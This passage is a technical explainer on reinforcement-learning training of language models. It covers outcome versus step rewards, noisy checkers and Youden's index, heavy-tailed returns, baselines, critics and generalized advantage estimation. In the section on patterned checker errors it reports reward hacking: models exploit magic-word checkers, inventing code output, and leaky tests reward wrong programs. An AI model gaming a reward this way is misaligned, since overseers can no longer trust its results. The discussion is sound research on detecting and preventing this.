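episodes. The full bound has a further factor for the complexity of the models, roughly the number of parameters to be learned. C_cov, the coverability, measures how widely the available policies can differ in what they visit. It is the smallest number C for which one fixed mix of situations and actions at each step contains every pair at least 1/C as often as any of the policies would reach it. For a single choice between A and B it is 2, since an even mix contains each option half as often as a policy that always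 chooses it. It can't exceed the number of situations times the number of actions.

The bound assumes that the models can closely represent the true rewards and values, as well as the result of calculating values one step back from any candidate. It applies to an algorithm that explores deliberately. In each round, the algorithm searches for the most optimistic combination of rewards and values that fits the data, then follows the corresponding policy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this search is computationally inefficient. Their bound is only about H times as large as a comparable bound for step rewards.

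The algorithm has to fit rewards and values together. Chen and colleagues give an example with two steps, in which only the second offers a real choice. The true reward is 0.20 for the first step, and 0.20 for action 1 or 0.19 for action 2 in the second. A rival explanation is that the first step gives no reward and the second gives 0.38 for action 1 or 0.39 for action 2. Both predict a total of 0.39 for action 2. A learner that first settles on the rival explanation and then plans with it can keep choosing action 2 forever, and never observe that action 1 gives a total of 0.40 rather than 0.38.

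### The price of a noisy final score

Trainers often have only a fixed set of old episodes. For this case, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that learning from one final score can require about H⁴/ε² episodes, when returns range from 0 to H. The known lower bound with rewards at each step is H³/ε². The paper also gives an algorithm that achieves the H⁴ rate. Its hard case is a simple chain with two actions per step and no randomness in what follows an action. The data include the best actions often enough that poor exploration can't explain the extra factor of H.

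The noise in the score can explain the missing factor of H. Ren and Xie allow any score between 0 and H that is right on average, including one that is always either 0 or H. The variance of such a score can reach H²/4, while the sum of H independent rewards between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most H/4, which is H times smaller. This explanation also fits the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose learner observes the actual sum and avoids the extra factor. A success-or-failure outcome after a long episode is closer to the noisier kind of score.

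A binary outcome can hide differences in quality even more thoroughly. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each episode into equal segments and gives the learner one signal per segment. Extra segments hardly help when the signal is the sum of the rewards, but they help exponentially when it is a thumbs up or down. The paper models the probability of a thumbs up as 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the segment's total reward. This curve is steep around x = 0 and almost flat far from it.

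The formula for two options gives about 66 judgments of each to tell a total of 1 from a total of 0, which have approval rates of 73% and 50%. Telling 7 from 6 takes about 10,900 of each, because the rates are much closer, at 99.91% and 99.75%. Shorter segments keep the totals in the range where the approval rate changes quickly. This matters when the goal is the underlying quality, but if the goal is the approval rate itself, the difference of 0.16 percentage points between 7 and 6 may not be worth detecting.

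Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) find the same contrast when situations share features, in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*. In their analysis, cutting episodes at specially chosen points gives no better guarantee than cutting them into equal segments.

### Problems where step rewards are exponentially cheaper

Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which hiding the step rewards is disastrous. The learner first picks one of many directions in a d-dimensional space, and one hidden direction is correct. Call the match between the chosen and hidden directions m, which is 1 for a perfect match and lower otherwise. The average rewards are

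first step: (1 + m + bonus) / 3

second step: (1 − m) / 3

The bonus is 1/3 for the correct direction and 0 for every other. With step rewards, the learner can see how close each guess was and find the correct direction in about d²/ε² episodes. In the total reward, m cancels. The expected return is 7/9 for the correct direction and 2/3 for every other, so the learner can't tell from the total how close a wrong guess was.

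The learner must then again test N unrelated options, and N grows exponentially with d. In this construction, 100 dimensions allow about 640 million directions, whereas d² is 10,000. This is consistent with the C_cov × H³/ε² bound, because the coverability here equals the number of directions. The exact cancellation is artificial, but a milder version could arise wherever an early gain tends to bring a later loss.

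A more familiar difficulty arises when an episode succeeds only if every step does, as in a proof that a single error invalidates. Ren and Xie show that learning from a fixed set of such episodes can require about 2^H of them, where H is the number of steps. If each of 20 steps has one right action and one wrong one, and the data come from choosing between them at random, about one episode in a million succeeds. The rest return 0 and give almost no information about which steps were wrong.

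### When outcome and step rewards are nearly equivalent

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, identify conditions under which a fixed set of episodes with only final totals is almost as useful as one with step rewards:

- The final reward is the sum of the step rewards.
- The description of each situation contains everything that affects what happens next.
- The data include every situation–action pair that the new policy would visit, reasonably often.
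- The true step rewards are among the candidates that the learner considers.

The learner fits a step-reward model to the totals and then trains on its estimates. With the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an error of at most ε in judging any policy takes about

H³ × C × log(|R|/δ) / ε²

episodes. Here |R| is the number of candidate reward models, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C is the largest factor by which the new policy visits any situation–action pair more often than the data do. If the old policy chose A 5% of the time and the new one always chooses it, C is 20. Jia and colleagues note that even with step rewards, the worst case requires about C/ε² episodes, so the extra cost of using totals is at most a power of H.

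The data need to cover individual steps, not whole sequences. If the old policy chose evenly between two actions at each of 20 steps, each action at each step appears in about half of the episodes, but any particular sequence appears in about one in a million.

It is enough for the data to cover each step, even if they don't cover every route, because different routes pass through the same situations. A model might credit too much to the steps before a situation and too little to the steps after it, and still get one route's total right because the errors cancel. But if the data combine many ways into the situation with many ways out, the model can fit all the totals only by making nearly the same error on every way in and the opposite error on every way out. These errors also cancel on new combinations, so the model predicts their totals correctly.

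This reasoning helps little with a language model when each token counts as an action. The situation is then the entire text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues point out that covering the steps then means covering whole sequences, which can take exponentially more data. The equivalence is more useful for a robot that can reach the same position by several routes.

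### What the worst-case bounds leave out

These bounds describe the hardest problem of a given size, for a learner that starts with no preference among the possibilities. A pretrained model already gives most possible responses to a prompt almost no probability, so outcomes have to separate only a few plausible ones. In the 20-step problem, a model that already gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, succeeds in 12% of episodes instead of one in a million.

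Prior knowledge can also replace some trials. Suppose the new treatment's rate is 0.55, and the clinic wants to be 95% sure that it is not 0.50. Starting from even odds, the clinic needs about 590 trials with typical results. If earlier knowledge favours 0.55 by four to one, it needs about 310. If earlier knowledge favours 0.50 by four to one, it needs about 865, so starting with confidence in the wrong rate makes learning slower than starting from even odds.

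A decision also needs fewer episodes when situations are alike. If A has the same advantage over B for all 20 kinds of patient, the clinic can pool their results and learn from 3,120 episodes instead of 62,400. If A helps most kinds but harms one, pooling hides the harm. A neural network pools to some extent automatically because it shares parameters across situations, but the trainer doesn't choose which situations the network treats as alike.

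The estimates are too optimistic in another respect, because they apply to well-designed tests and algorithms that explore deliberately. Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of episodes REINFORCE needs may grow exponentially with H when good actions are hard to discover. Even with one decision and two options, a test can tell A from B with 3,120 episodes, while the plain policy gradient needs roughly two million to shift clearly towards A at Mei and colleagues' cautious step size.

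## Sorting the errors that more episodes remove from those they leave

The calculations so far assume that returns average out to the right number, and fairly quickly. Whether they do depends on the kind of error:

- Independent noise of moderate size averages out at a known rate.
- Rare, large gains or losses also average out, but the average misleads until enough of them have occurred.
- Errors that depend on the action or the situation do not average out, so more episodes make the policy surer of the wrong thing.

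### Independent noise

Noise is independent when the luck in one episode doesn't help predict the luck in the next. The typical error in an average of n episodes is then σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single return. Option A in the running example succeeds 55% of the time, so σ is about 0.5 and the error is about 0.05 after 100 episodes and 0.005 after 10,000.

A trainer can test for this kind of noise by splitting the episodes into batches. Averages over batches of 400 should spread half as widely as averages over batches of 100. If the spread shrinks by less than half, either the episodes share some of their luck, as trades made on the same day do, or a few extreme returns dominate the averages.

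### Rare, large gains and losses

If a loss has probability p, the chance of n episodes without one is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% at about n = 3/p, so it takes about 300 episodes to be 95% sure of seeing a one-in-a-hundred loss at least once. Consider three options:

| Option | Possible returns | True mean | Mean after clipping to ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 300 (1%) or 0 (99%) | 3 | 0.10 |
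| Steady | 1 (always) | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | −200 (1%) or 2 (99%) | −0.02 | 1.88 |

After 100 episodes of the risky option, 37% of runs have not had a loss. Every return in those runs is 2, so the average is 2 and an error estimate based on the spread of returns is zero.

One warning sign is that a few episodes account for most of the total return. That sign is missing if no extreme return has occurred yet. But even after n episodes without a loss, a loss rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible. After 100 such episodes of the risky option, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, a loss of more than about 31 would make the risky option worse than the steady one. The data can't rule out such a loss, so the trainer has to use other knowledge to judge whether one could happen.

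When the loss occurs, it is 100 times as large as the usual return, and without a baseline the update is too. Trainers often prevent such large updates by clipping, which replaces any return outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. In the table, clipping reverses the order of all three options, and more episodes can't correct this error because they bring the averages closer to the wrong values. Dividing every return by 200 would keep the order but make ordinary updates tiny. Clipping is safer when the extreme values are recording mistakes or affect every option equally.

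Rank-based rewards replace each return with its position among the others, so no single return can dominate. But ranking discards the size of the differences. If a trainer ranks one return from each option, 98% of the time the order is risky, steady, long shot, again the reverse of the true order.

Median-of-means limits the influence of extreme returns while still estimating the true mean. As *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) explains, the method divides the returns into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. One extreme return can distort only one group's average. If the returns have finite variance, the error is of the same order as that of an ordinary average of normally distributed returns.

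The groups must still be large enough to contain the rare event. With 3,000 episodes of the risky option in groups of 20, about 82% of the groups contain no loss, so the median of the group means is almost certainly 2. With groups of 100, the middle groups usually contain one loss each, and the median is −0.02. Median-of-means is better suited to comparing options than to training directly, because the policy gradient needs a number for every episode.

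### Errors tied to the action or the situation

Suppose a clinic records every result of treatment B, but 40% of the patients who recover on treatment A never come back to report it. A's true success rate is 55%, but its recorded rate is 0.33/(0.33 + 0.45), or 42%. B's true and recorded rates are both 50%. With 100 recorded results for each treatment, B has the higher recorded rate about 85% of the time, and with 1,000, 99.97% of the time.

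A confounding circumstance, which affects both the choice and the result, can do the same even when the records are complete. Suppose half the patients have a severe form of the illness. A succeeds in 40% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones, while B succeeds in 35% and 65%. If doctors give A to 80% of severe cases but only 20% of mild ones, and B to the rest, A's overall success rate is 46% and B's is 59%, although A is better for both groups.

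More records of the same kind can't reveal either problem, because larger batches will agree more closely even if they share the same error. The trainer needs an independent check for each action. The clinic could phone a sample of patients who didn't return and compare treatments among patients who were equally ill. If the error is larger for one action than for another, more episodes won't remove the difference.

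### Youden's index

Automatic checkers can make similar mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the checkers used to train language models. On one set of math problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

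Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two kinds of mistake in a single number, Youden's index:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that decides by coin toss. It is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker above and 0.50 for the language model.

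Their model classes every response as correct or wrong and assumes that the checker errs independently at fixed rates. A correct response then earns J more than a wrong one on average. They study group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If p is the probability of a wrong response, then for small steps and large groups

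rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. When J is positive, wrong responses die out. When it is negative, they take over, and when it is zero, there is no systematic change.

The table compares two checkers for a prompt that the model answers correctly half the time. The last column gives results from a separate experiment with the same error rates.

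| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J | Share of responses accepted | Average advantage, correct | Average advantage, wrong | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 55% | +0.70 | −0.70 | 18.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 55% | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.16% |

Both checkers accept 55% of responses, so the average reward does not show which one is harmful. To estimate J, a trainer has to check some responses with a more reliable method.

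Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training, 20.8% after training with a perfect checker, and 13.4% after training at J = 0.

Luck in outcomes has the same effect as this kind of checker error. If we treat success as a verdict that the policy chose the better option, the true-positive rate is A's 55% and the false-positive rate is B's 50%. J is then 0.05, so learning is slow but in the right direction. Luck alone can't make J negative, because the better option by definition has the higher expected return. But the clinic's missing records give a J of −0.08, and the confounded records give −0.13.

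### Whether random errors only slow learning

Rad and colleagues sum up their result as "rate, not fate", meaning that if J is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Their experiment supports the change of direction at J = 0, but it can't confirm that the policy ends up in the same place. After 1,410 steps, the J = 0.7 runs were still 2.2 points behind training with a perfect checker, and nobody knows whether they would have caught up.

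The mix of errors also mattered. At J = 0.3, a checker whose only errors were rejecting correct programs led to 16.0% accuracy, and one whose only errors were accepting wrong programs led to 14.6%. Rad and colleagues' formulas for late training predict the opposite, although they take this result as support for them. In the formulas, the share of wrong responses falls as 1/t² if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does.

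The equation for early training fits the result better. When a model solves a problem only 13% of the time, a checker that rejects many correct answers gives few rewards, so σ is small and each update is larger. The equation predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast as with the other checker. In groups of eight, the ratio falls to about 1.25 because most groups receive no reward.

"Rate, not fate" also fails when training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors then lower the final accuracy, however long training lasts. Under their formula, a model that starts at 20% accuracy with a penalty strength of 1 settles at about 68% with a perfect checker, but at 51% with the J = 0.7 checker in the table. At half that strength, it settles at nearly 100%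 with the perfect checker and 92% with the other. Rad and colleagues find a similar balance point in their model.

In practice, tolerance for random errors varies widely. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model lost at most 1 percentage point on a programming task with up to 20% noise, and about 2 points with 30%. In a different study, reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4. A model's existing habits can also matter more than J, since even random rewards have raised some models' test scores.

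### Correcting for random errors

If a trainer knows the error rates, they can restore the correct average reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

With the J = 0.7 checker, an accepted response gets a reward of (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. Correct responses average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.

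The correction also multiplies the noise by 1/J, so it doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed to tell two responses apart. Applying the correction before GRPO's normalization has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes the added constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore apply it after normalization. With error rates estimated for real reward models, they gained up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming.

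The method assumes that the checker treats all wrong responses to a prompt alike. Gupta and Joshi report that when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, a related correction failed even with the true error rates. Only re-verifying the answer key worked.

### When errors follow a pattern

J averages over all wrong responses, so it can be high even when the checker always accepts one kind of wrong response. Suppose a policy gives a correct answer 50% of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 49%, and a wrong answer containing a magic word 1%. The checker accepts 90% of correct answers, no ordinary wrong answers, and every answer with the magic word. The false-positive rate is 2%, and J is 0.88. But an answer with the magic word earns an average reward of 1, while a correct answer earns 0.9, so a policy trained to maximize reward eventually always uses the word. The false-positive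 rate is then 100%, J is −0.1, and accuracy is zero.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) produced failures of this kind by deliberately adding errors to a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any response containing "python", the model learned to write code and invent the code's output. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model added the word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because once every response earned a reward, the model had nothing left to learn from.

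Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a trigger appears at first and whether responses containing it tend to be correct. A checker's overall error rate predicts results poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results.

Wrong rejections did less damage, because the model could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A correct checker at every tenth step largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing collapse required one at every second step.

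Errors that persist do not always spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) preregistered its main hypotheses and statistical tests, then trained a model on programming problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. One group of runs used those tests, about three per problem, and the other replaced them with about 105 additional tests per problem. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and 250 problems.

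Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. But on held-out problems, the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 points better, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75, below the preregistered margin of 1.5. Of the rewarded programs, 8.8% failed the extra tests. About half of these had real bugs, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests.

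The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training. Zhang also trained two other models for 800 steps and found no growth, although one of those tests could easily have missed a modest rise. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, which suggests that training rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

Zhang's result probably differs from that of Egashira and colleagues because a magic word works on every problem, while a weak set of tests accepts particular wrong programs for one problem. Wrong and correct programs that pass the same tests also get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong ones. Zhang's result covers small models and short programs, and a more capable model might find a shortcut that works across many problems.

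A trainer can look for such errors before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This measure predicted which problems would later have the most wrongly rewarded programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The policy changes during training, so the trainer should repeat the check on the policy's new responses.

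### Errors that help

Some incorrect rewards speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policies that get stuck on mediocre responses because they produce them much more often than the best ones. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.6 and a probability of 40%, and the rest earn 0. The expected return is 0.25. If each response has its own parameter, the average push on that parameter is the response's probability times its advantage:

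- mediocre response: 0.40 × (0.6 − 0.25) = 0.14
- best response: 0.01 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.0075

The push on the mediocre response is about 19 times as strong as the push on the best one. If the trainer wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of 0, the expected return drops to 0.01, the push on that response becomes −0.004, and the push on the best one rises to 0.0099. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay near a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time, so this error can save a lot of training. For the same reason, partial credit can backfire when partly correct answers are much more common than fully correct ones.

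They also show that errors on very unlikely responses hardly matter, but their guarantee holds only if the initial probability of those responses is exponentially small in the length of training. A rare trigger could therefore still spread in a long run, as some did in the arithmetic experiments.

The theory assumes a single prompt, a simple policy and exact gradients, which account for even those responses that a real run would almost never sample. If the best response appears 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight rollouts would not contain it. If the mediocre response also earned 0, every reward in those groups would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from them. Withholding partial credit therefore helps only if the policy samples the best response often enough to learn from it.

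## Choosing a baseline and an advantage estimate

When rewards are right on average, their only remaining error is noise, and a trainer can remove some of it without collecting more episodes. The amount a trainer can remove depends on where the noise comes from.

### Three sources of variance

The variance of a return R has three parts:

Var(R) = Var(V(s)) + E[Var(q(s, a) | s)] + E[Var(R | s, a)]

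Here V(s) is the value of situation s, q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s, and E is an average over episodes. The first part comes from differences between situations, the second from differences between actions in the same situation, and the third from luck after the action.

In the earlier clinic, half the cases are severe, and treatment A succeeds 5 percentage points more often than B in both severe and mild cases. If the policy picks each treatment half the time in both groups, the value is 0.375 for severe cases and 0.675 for mild ones.

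| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 0.0225 | 9.0% |
| Actions | 0.0006 | 0.3% |
| Luck | 0.2263 | 90.7% |

An ordinary baseline depends only on the situation, so subtracting it removes only the first row. The second row has to stay because the policy needs to learn it.

The variance in reward splits differently for mathematics problems. If a model solves half of its problems 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, differences between problems make up 81% of the variance, and a separate baseline for each problem removes that share. The remaining 19% comes from differences between responses to the same problem.

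### What a baseline saves

The running example has only one situation, but a baseline still helps. The noise in the gradient depends on the average square of (return − baseline), so without a baseline it depends on how far the returns are from zero as well as how much they vary.

When the policy picks A and B equally often, the true gradient is 0.0125. Without a baseline, the estimate from one episode has a variance of 0.1311. Averaging n episodes divides the variance by n, so the noise falls to the size of the signal when

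n = variance / gradient² = 0.1311 / 0.0125² ≈ 840

With the value of 0.525 as the baseline, the variance is 0.0622 and n is about 400 episodes. The gradient averaged over that many episodes still points the wrong way about 16% of the time. Meeting the standard for a medical trial takes 7.85 times as many episodes, or 3,120, the same number as a direct comparison of success rates. Without the baseline, it takes about 6,600.

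No constant baseline does better here than the value itself. A baseline that differs from the value by e needs about 400 + 1,600e² episodes, so an error of 0.1 adds only 16 episodes. *V0.5* (2026) proves a similar general result, an upper bound on the gradient's variance that grows with the baseline's mean squared error.

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance of the gradient itself into the same three sources. By this method, all of the remaining 0.0622 is luck. The paper examines baselines that also depend on the action, with a correction that keeps the average gradient right. On a simulated humanoid robot trained with full returns, luck added so much variance that even a perfect baseline of this kind would hardly have helped. Errors in the learned value function added far more variance than making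 the baseline depend on the action could remove. The paper traces the gains reported in earlier work to details of the code that had biased the gradient.

### Averages as baselines

Any baseline that does not depend on the action being evaluated leaves the gradient unbiased. The common choices differ mainly in the computing resources they need and in how they fail.

| Baseline | Main cost | Unbiased? | Sign of failure |
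|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | Almost none | Yes, if it contains only earlier returns | The average advantage stays far from zero |
| Leave-one-out average | Several rollouts per situation | Yes | Many updates are exactly zero |
| Minimum-variance average | A gradient size for each episode | Yes, if estimated from other episodes | The policy becomes nearly certain while returns are still mediocre |
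| Learned critic | A second model | Yes, with the full return | Its predictions do no better than a constant |

A running average is out of date whenever the policy or the reward changes. If the success rate suddenly drops from 80% to 10%, the average advantage is about −0.7 until new returns replace the old ones. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a writing task by twice changing which style earned a reward. A running average of the last 128 rewards recovered more slowly than a learned critic. Including the current return in its own baseline does less harm. If that return has weight w in the average, the expected update is multiplied by 1 − w.

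The leave-one-out method samples G rollouts for one situation and uses the average return of the other G − 1 as each rollout's baseline. The noise in that average raises the running example's 400 episodes to about 800 for G = 2 and 455 for G = 8. When all the returns in a group are equal, every update from that group is zero.

The minimum-variance baseline gives more weight to episodes that would move the parameters further:

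b* = E[R × ‖∇log π‖²] / E[‖∇log π‖²]

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives this formula by writing the variance as a function of b and setting its derivative to zero. In the running example, when the policy chooses each action half the time, both actions have the same gradient size, so b* equals the value. When the policy chooses A 99% of the time, b* is 0.5005 and the value is 0.5495, but using b* instead of the value lowers the variance by only about 1%.

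Computing the size of every episode's gradient takes a lot of compute. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) avoids this by assuming that each token contributes equally and independently to the gradient, so that a response's length can serve as its weight. A correct answer of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 900 give a baseline of 0.1 instead of the unweighted 0.5. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) shows that if the episodes come from an older policy, the baseline's weights must also include the importance weights. Chung and colleagues found that the baseline that minimizes gradient variance can still let a policy commit to a second-best option.

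### One response per prompt

A trainer who returns to the same prompts can keep a separate record for each one. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, store two numbers per prompt, α for successes and β for failures. The baseline is α/(α + β). After a response with reward r, which is 0 or 1, they update the record:

α ← ρα + r

β ← ρβ + (1 − r)

The factor ρ gives older results less weight. It ranges from 0.875 to 0.96 and is lower when the policy has changed more since the prompt last came up. For example, if α and β are both 4 and ρ is 0.875, a success gets an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and the baseline then rises to 4.5/8 = 0.5625. Because the advantage uses the old baseline, the gradient stays unbiased before any further processing.

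Xu and Ding start each record with eight responses from the untrained model. They then sample one response per prompt, choosing prompts with uncertain results more often, and normalize the advantages across the whole batch. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a Python tool and compared the method with GRPO, which used eight responses per prompt. Both methods used 2,048 responses per round. Averaged over five competition benchmarks, the results were:

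| Model | Majority vote of 32 responses | Single response |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1% | 48.1% |
| GRPO | 60.4% | 55.7% |
| Single-stream Policy Optimization | 63.8% | 56.0% |

The gain is therefore mostly in majority voting. For single responses, GRPO was ahead on two of the five benchmarks.

The baseline cut the variance of the advantages by nearly 50%, which suggests that about half of the variance in rewards came from differences between prompts. Removing the baseline severely reduced accuracy in a smaller experiment. Starting without the eight initial responses made accuracy drop early, and it never fully caught up.

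The method also avoids waiting for the slowest response in a group. In a simulation, collecting the first 24 of 48 responses to finish took 112 seconds, against 486 seconds with groups. But if the trainer discards the unfinished responses, the policy learns less from long solutions, and training on more episodes won't correct that. The simulation doesn't measure this risk.

Hou and colleagues also sample one response per prompt but prefer a learned critic. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students, their model scored 97.3% with the critic and 79.8% with an average of each prompt's last eight rewards. The model had scored 80.4% before this training, so training with the simple average did not improve it. However, that average lacked the adjustable forgetting and the initial responses that Xu and Ding use, so the result is weak evidence against their method.

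### Learned critics

A critic can estimate the value of situations that were not in its training data, and of every point within a response, but it usually takes up about as much memory as the policy. In *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a computer terminal, the critic has the same architecture and size as the policy but outputs a single number instead of text.

Trainers usually monitor a critic by its explained variance:

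explained variance = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

Explained variance is 1 when the critic predicts every return perfectly and 0 when its prediction is constant. A negative value means that subtracting the critic's prediction adds variance. In early runs of *T1*, explained variance was −39, so the differences between returns and predictions had 40 times the variance of the returns. Raising the critic's learning rate from 10 times the policy's to 20 times brought it to +0.11. *EasyPPO* (2026) also tracks the size of the critic's gradients, which can reveal unstable training.

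Luck limits explained variance. In the clinic with severe and mild cases, even a perfect critic reaches only 0.09 if it uses only information about the patient from before treatment, and in the running example it reaches 0. A value near zero can therefore mean that the critic is poor or that the outcome is unpredictable. A trainer who can restart from the same point can distinguish these cases by averaging the outcomes of several continuations.

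Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for mathematics in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They trained models with PPO, which normally uses a critic, and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 points within a response. The chance of success often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

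They offer two explanations. The usual training target for the critic is the final reward R at every token, and the average squared error over a response then splits into

(average prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions within the response

The second term penalizes any change in the predictions. With unlimited data, the true values would still minimize the total error, because each point would appear with both good and bad endings, but in a real run, most points appear only once. Neighbouring tokens also produce nearly identical updates, which pull their predictions together.

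To fix this, Li and colleagues train the critic at only three points in each response, plus a fourth near the end of long ones. On seven mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 37.6% to 45.6%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 48.5% to 50.5%. The smaller model reached only 36.6% with three randomly placed points, so the points must be well spaced as well as few.

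### Generalized advantage estimation

A critic can also replace part of the observed return by judging the situation an action led to, before the final result is known. The change in its prediction over one step, plus any reward r received on the way, is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where γ is the discount factor, usually 1 for language models. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine these changes into one estimate of the advantage:

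Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the return minus V(s_t). The critic then serves only as a baseline, so its errors cause no bias. With λ = 0, only the first change remains. This removes the effect of later luck, but the estimate is unbiased only if the critic is right.

Suppose patients in the running example have a check-up before the final result. After A, the true chance of recovery is 0.55, but the critic predicts 0.45. After B, it correctly predicts 0.50. The estimated advantage of a treatment is then

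(1 − λ) × prediction at the check-up + λ × final result − 0.525

| λ | Average lead of A, correct critic | Episodes needed | Average lead of A, wrong critic | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.05 | 1 | −0.05 | Learns B |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | 100 | 0 | Learns nothing |
| 0.75 | +0.05 | 220 | +0.025 | 900 |
| 1 | +0.05 | 400 | +0.05 | 400 |

The episode counts are again for noise equal to the signal. Training needs much less data at lower values of λ if the critic is correct. But with the wrong critic, the policy learns to prefer B at any λ below 0.5, however many episodes it trains on, unless the critic improves.

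Luck can also cause the critic's error. A critic trained on 20 patients after A, nine of whom recovered, would reasonably predict 0.45, and nine or fewer recoveries occur about 25% of the time. Using the critic then replaces the luck in the current outcome with the luck in earlier ones.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the critic was initialized from a reward model trained to score finished responses. The reward model gave low scores to unfinished responses, so the critic's predictions tended to rise as a response grew, whatever its quality, and early tokens received inflated advantages. The final reward could do little to correct this, because with λ = 0.95 it has a weight of only 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 places before the end. The model's responses became shorter and its accuracy on AIME problems fell.

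Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy, then used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy during the main run. This method reached 49.0% accuracy on AIME, compared with 5.6% for ordinary PPO. They also argue that any value function can be used in the policy's estimate without adding bias, which is true of the prediction subtracted as a baseline. But when λ is below 1, the estimate also includes later predictions, which can mislead, as the check-up example shows.

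*VAPO* (2025) adopted the separate settings and also adjusted λ to the length L of the response. Later work uses the same rule:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The final step's weight at the first token is then about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. Hou and colleagues set α to 1.5, which gives a weight of 51%. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) sets it to 0.4, which gives 8% and makes the estimate rely much more on the critic.

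Qi and colleagues tested critics on 1,460 problems that the model could already sometimes solve, so a sound method should have solved nearly all of them. Training was stable with λ = 1, but with λ = 0.99 it was stable only after they restricted the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. When the critic's targets contained its own earlier predictions, explained variance quickly approached 1 even though the policy remained unstable. Explained variance is informative only when measured against observed returns.

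With these repairs, a method with a critic and one response per prompt matched or beat a group method with 16 responses per prompt, when both used the same total number of responses. The comparison leaves out the extra computation and memory the critic needs, so it supports using a critic most strongly where outcomes are harder to obtain than computing power.

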